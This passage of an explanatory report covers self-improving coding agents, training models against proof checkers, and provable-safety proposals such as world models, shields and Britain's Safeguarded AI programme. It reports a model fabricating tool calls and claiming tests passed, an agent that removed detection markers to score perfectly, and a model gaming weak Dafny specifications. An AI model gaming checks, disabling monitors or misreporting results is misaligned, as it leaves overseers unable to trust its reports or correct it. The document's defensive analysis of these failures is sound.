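| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents added features such as replacing a single piece of text in a file, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The improvements also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19.0% for the first agent to 59.5% for the best one.

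The Polyglot results show why a search needs separate test tasks. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but 16.5 on the full benchmark. About a third of the initial gain was therefore specific to those 50 tasks or due to chance, which is expected when a search keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The team also gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to develop an agent that would stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing commands and their results. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out both without running anything, for example reporting that all tests had passed.

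To detect imitated tool calls, the team had the software insert special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Scores ranged from 0 to 2. Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another, agent 114, scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers needed for detection.

The team had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and reports that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see that code. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the markers.

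Requiring a proof wouldn't have stopped agent 114 either. If the utility function is this score, removing the markers increases it, and a Gödel machine could correctly prove that the change was worth making.

### Systems that can edit more of themselves

The search that produced the best SWE-bench agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents, so an agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how well its descendants will do. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by evaluating an agent together with all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from that project that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the value from benchmark results, so the theorem doesn't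 restore the guarantee that proof would have given.

Other systems let an agent change more. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the agent that does the task and the agent that designs improvements into one editable program, so the system can also change how it improves itself. It also applies the method beyond coding. The more code a system can edit, the harder it is to be sure that none of that code affects its own score.

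### Learning from a checker's verdicts

A checker can also grade a model's attempts during training. Tan, who trained models to write verified Dafny programs, used a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If a successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25. The training then makes the successful attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the other three less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

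The difficulty of the problems therefore matters a great deal. If the model solves a problem half the time, four attempts have an 87.5% chance of including both successes and failures. If it solves the problem 1% or 99% of the time, that chance is only about 4%.

A self-play system writes its own problems to try to keep them at a useful level of difficulty. One model, or one role of the same model, writes formal statements, and another tries to prove them. The prover learns from the proofs that the checker accepts. The writer receives a reward for statements that the prover can prove sometimes but not always, so it has to write harder ones as the prover improves. People don't need to write the problems or grade the answers. AlphaProof used a related method, training on problem variants written by Gemini.

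### What the reward leaves out

A sound checker accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem is pointless. If the model that writes the statements is rewarded whenever the prover succeeds, it can produce endless statements like 2 + 2 = 4. Rewarding difficulty prevents this, but the model can instead produce statements that are hard and useless, such as the exact product of two very long numbers. People therefore have to make the reward reflect what is worth proving, or choose the starting problems.

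Statements written by people or other models can also be poor training material. Weak specifications inflated the scores in Tan's first run, which also gave partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. The model exploited the specifications in two main ways.

In one task, "Cowbell Packing", the specification required only that the answer be at least zero. The model's program always returned 0, and it passed. In another, "Farm-area", the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1, and required the program to return the same value. The model's program called the helper, so it was correct, but the model earned a full reward without working out how to solve the problem.

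Tan then removed unsuitable tasks and trained again. In a third run, a larger model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Run | Measure on unseen tasks | Before training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7-billion-parameter model | Score for one attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks, 7-billion-parameter model | Score for one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
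| Filtered tasks, 30-billion-parameter model | Verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

For the last change, the rise from 5.4% to 31.1% is a fairer estimate of what the training achieved than the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% given in the thesis's abstract, because it compares the same model before and after. The abstract's figures come from different models, numbers of attempts and measures.

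A flaw in the checker would be more dangerous than a weak specification. A genuine proof usually solves one problem, whereas a trick that makes the checker accept anything works on every problem, so training on any problem would reinforce it. Suppose the model uses such a trick in one attempt in 100,000, and each round of training doubles the odds. After 17 rounds, it would use the trick more than half the time. The kernel bugs found in 2026 show that such flaws exist even in mature proof assistants.

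### Keeping the checker out of the system's reach

The first precaution is to store the specification and the checker where the system can't write to them. The case of Agent 114 shows that any records the checker uses as evidence need the same protection. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox with time limits and kept every version for inspection. They also suggest giving future systems an unchangeable part that can evaluate and stop the rest.

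In the third run, Tan's reward subtracted 0.5 from any attempt that changed the specification or used a command that bypasses verification. A penalty works only when the system detects the cheating. It is safer to have a separate program insert the model's code into a trusted copy of the specification, so the model never submits the specification. Tan's later runs partly did this by asking the model for separate pieces of code and inserting them into a template.

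People should also recheck a sample of accepted proofs with a checker that training never used. The second checker's verdicts must not affect the reward, or the model may learn to fool both checkers. People can also test the training checker by including statements known to be false among the training problems. If it accepts a proof of one, it has a flaw, and training should stop until somebody fixes it.

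These tests don't reveal weak specifications, so someone has to read some of the accepted work. A random sample can easily miss a trick that has only just appeared, so it also helps to look for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the success rate. Tan's logs covered only five unseen problems at each stage, but they showed that the model's programs had become short and almost identical, and reading them revealed both kinds of exploit.

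Only a person should change the specification. A Gödel machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function, so if that function contains a mistake, the machine may be able to prove that correcting it would be harmful. A system that tries to maximise its score has a similar problem. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks for quality, and his filter kept 1,149 of 2,334. The smaller model then finished training with a score of 9.7%, compared with 53.9% in the earlier run. A system free to choose its tasks by score would have kept the flawed ones.

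## From checked outputs to guarantees about the physical world

Some researchers want AI systems to prove both that their answers are correct and that their actions are safe. A drone would take off only with a proof that the flight obeys its safety rules, and a DNA synthesiser would refuse any order that came without a safety proof. Unlike a proof about numbers, such a proof needs a description of how the physical world will respond.

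### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that if nobody can prove a system safe, a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people, will very probably find a weakness in it. But even the most intelligent AGI can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, so people could use its proofs without trusting it.

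Their plan relies on machines that check a proof before they act. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat several separate checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect these deployed systems to be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify easily. They want AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. People would still decide on the specifications, with help from AI.

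*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework and argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely in tests, but that record is weaker evidence that it will be safe in future if other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

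The framework has three components. The last column of the table applies them to an invented example, a delivery vehicle moving at 20 metres per second towards a barrier.

| Component | Purpose | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world | The barrier is 99 to 101 metres away. The brakes respond within half a second and then cut the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. |
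| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The vehicle never touches the barrier. |
| Verifier | Checks that an output meets the specification in the world model | A program checks the longest possible stopping distance. |

### A plan with a proof attached

An untrusted AI system could control this vehicle as follows.

1. The system proposes a plan: hold the present speed for two seconds, then brake.
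2. It attaches a proof. The vehicle covers 20 × 2 = 40 metres before the order to brake, at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes respond, and at most 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. The total is at most 90 metres.
3. The verifier checks each step and compares the total with 99 metres, the shortest distance to the barrier that the model allows.
4. The plan passes with 9 metres to spare, and a trusted controller carries it out.

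Stopping could take 110 metres under a plan to wait three seconds before braking, so no valid proof of that plan exists. Avni and colleagues, whose tax example came up earlier, have also implemented their method for an autonomous vehicle's compliance with published rules.

Now suppose the road is icy, and the brakes cut the speed by only 3 metres per second every second. The vehicle needs about 67 metres to stop instead of 40, so it hits the barrier. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than is possible on this road.

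### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the most substantial critiques of these proposals. A co-author of the framework quotes and answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's first objection is that nobody has a complete model of the world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't provide a full set of rules for deducing what a machine will do to its surroundings, so any proof will be about a simplified model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

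Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physical theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The model also doesn't have to be complete. For example, the vehicle's model specifies only how weak the brakes can be, not how they work. The reply to Dickson calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

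A model that overapproximates too much rules out every useful action. To cover icy roads, for example, the vehicle's model could assume that the brakes cut the speed by only 1 metre per second every second. The vehicle would then need 200 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and no plan that starts at that speed would pass.

This is a serious problem when people are part of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving the plan safe for all of them. That could work for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But a critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. It is hard to see which behaviours a model could safely rule out for someone reading a chatbot's advice.

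Dickson's second objection is that a prediction also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect in enough detail for most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even perfect knowledge of physical laws wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

The advocates answer that a proof may need only a range for each quantity. The vehicle's plan is safe for any starting distance from 99 to 101 metres, so a one-metre measurement error doesn't matter. This approach works well for braking distances but poorly for a new virus, because nobody knows a short list of measurements that would determine whether the virus is harmful.

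For the virus, a better approach is to prove something easier. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Given a list of those pathogens, the machine can check each order against it without a model of the human body. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, but the synthesiser would still prevent some attacks.

The third objection is that no deployed physical system has a proof this strong. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. In reply, the co-author cites existing or near-term uses in passenger aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles. Formal methods help in such industries, but a proof about railway signals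 doesn't rule out a broken rail.

Advocates also want to make the systems themselves easier to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with well-defined problems, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues describe building larger systems from simple verified sensors, memory and processors. This avoids having to prove things about machines that were not designed to be verified, but it means replacing a great deal of existing equipment.

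Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. The reply rejects this, because a proof can instead show that a probability is no higher than some limit, for example that a part has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a certain temperature. The framework does explicitly allow such limits. The accusation is fairer when applied to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that their approach is the only hope for a guaranteed way to control AGI.

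A correct proof can guarantee how a machine behaves only if it describes that machine. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme on verification, notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question. Someone buying a DNA synthesiser can recheck the proof on any computer but can't easily confirm that the circuits inside the machine match the proof's description. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

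### A one-in-a-billion proof and a 1% doubt

Suppose a proof shows that a system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, if the world model is right. Suppose also that the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. If the model is wrong, the proof gives no protection, so the worst case is that harm is certain. The overall chance of harm is then at most

0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

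which is about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, but halving the doubt about the model would halve the total. The true risk may be well below 1%, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If it does so one time in 1,000, the total is about one in 100,000. But that figure would have to come from evidence outside the proof.

The 1% figure also needs evidence. By the same arithmetic as for random tests of a program, engineers could support it with about 300 independent trials in which the model matched reality. A figure of one in a billion would need about three billion such trials.

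Even those trials could mislead if an AI system searches for plans that the verifier will accept. AlphaEvolve found functions that its scorer wrongly rated as excellent, and a planner could similarly choose one of the rare plans for which the world model is wrong. The model would then be more likely to be wrong about the chosen plan than about the ordinary plans in the trials.

Uncertainty about the model also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*. If a proof covers *n* steps, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one step a second and *ε* = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 99.4% for a minute but only 70% for an hour.

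They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter proofs are easier to find, but splitting an hour into 60 separate proofs doesn't by itself change the 70%. The improvement comes from comparing the model with fresh observations before each new period.

A run-time monitor makes this comparison continuously. When the observations don't fit the model, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup. If the monitor catches 99% of the model's errors in time, and the backup then always prevents harm, the 1% limit falls to about 0.01%. But the backup must not depend on the same mistake. In the vehicle example, the backup would be the brakes, which fail on the same ice that makes the model wrong.

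Monitoring is still useful when a guarantee depends on a model of the world, because it covers the case in which the model is wrong. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supports monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection does work against anyone who claims certainty about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can also use the model to identify what to test. For the vehicle, they can measure the brakes, the delay and the distance sensor under varied conditions, and the proof then covers every plan the verifier accepts. Without the proof, they would have to test the plans directly.

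### Blocking unsafe actions while a system runs

A shield is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and replaces any that would violate the specification. It only has to make sure that a trusted backup could still keep the system safe after the next action, so it doesn't need a proof about the whole plan.

Suppose the vehicle's AI system chooses an action once a second, and the barrier is at least 75 metres away. At 20 metres per second, the backup needs up to 50 metres to stop the vehicle, including the distance travelled during the half-second delay.

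- The AI system proposes holding its speed for another second. That would leave at least 55 metres, so the shield allows it.
- A second later, the system makes the same proposal. That could leave only 35 metres, so the shield blocks it and brakes. The vehicle stops with at least 5 metres to spare.

The reply to Dickson describes a design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller operates only while a simpler one can still return the system to safety. The proof has to cover only a short time ahead, and the advanced controller can be a neural network of any size because the shield does not inspect its internals.

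A shield needs a backup action that works from every state the shield allows. Stopping usually works for a delivery vehicle, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The shield's calculations also depend on a world model, so its guarantee would fail on ice too if the model doesn't account for ice.

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot shows that a model can be useful without any proof of its accuracy. The robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody certified how far it could differ from a real bat, but that hardly matters for a game.

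### Proving a property of a network

A shield checks a network's outputs one at a time, without predicting what the network would do next. Some researchers instead try to prove, before anyone uses a network, that its outputs have a certain property for every input in some range. No check is then necessary while the network runs, but the proof has to account for the network's internal calculations.

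A tiny network shows how such a proof works. Its input *x* is between 0 and 1, and it computes

*a* = max(0, *x*),  *b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5),  *y* = *a* − *b*

The claim is that the output *y* never exceeds 0.5. Interval arithmetic alone can't prove this, because it bounds *a* between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, which only shows that *y* is at most 1. The verifier therefore proves the claim by splitting it into two cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, then *b* is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 0.5. If *x* is larger, then *b* is *x* − 0.5 and *y* is exactly 0.5.

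Each unit that takes a maximum can double the number of cases. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version used 45 small networks, each with 300 such units. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn. A network with 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>.

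In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for verifying neural networks that avoids examining most of the possible cases. They used it to prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and to find inputs that violated another. One proven property was that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for giving no warning stays below a fixed limit. This property covers only the network's scores, so proving that the aircraft don't collide would also require a model of their sensors and movements.

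Later verifiers have handled some image networks with millions of parameters, but usually for much narrower claims, such as that tiny changes to one particular photograph won't change its label. There is no single size limit, because the difficulty also depends on the claim and the network's design. Large language models are far bigger, and most of what people want from them, such as never giving harmful advice, has no precise specification to prove.

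For controllers, a certificate can make the proof much shorter. Suppose *x* is a machine's distance from its target, and each step multiplies *x* by a factor between 0.3 and 0.8. Since 0.8² = 0.64, *x*² falls by at least 36% at every step, so the machine must approach its target. A quantity like *x*², which keeps falling until the system settles, is called a Lyapunov function.

Finding a suitable function by hand may be hopeless for complicated controllers, but researchers can train a second neural network to serve as one. A checker must then confirm that the function's value decreases throughout the relevant range. Ammann hopes to extend this method to networks that control power grids, for which she thinks an ordinary proof may not be feasible.

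### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was meant to come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed, set out in 2024 to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

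The programme has since moved £18 million from a planned specialised machine-learning team to general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the competition to fund the team because ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities it was supposed to develop.

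ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. It now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also said that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity has a stronger record of success. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The tests were run on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Withstanding these attacks didn't prove that the helicopter would fly safely.

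In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page gave no measured results from these projects. It also described a pharmaceutical supply chain team that had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models, but the page reported no failure rate or proven bound for a working system.

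ARIA's change of direction is weak evidence for Dickson's view, because ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure to model the physical world. But the change also postponed the experiment that could have answered his third objection by deploying a physical system with a proven limit on harm and comparing that limit with the system's measured record.
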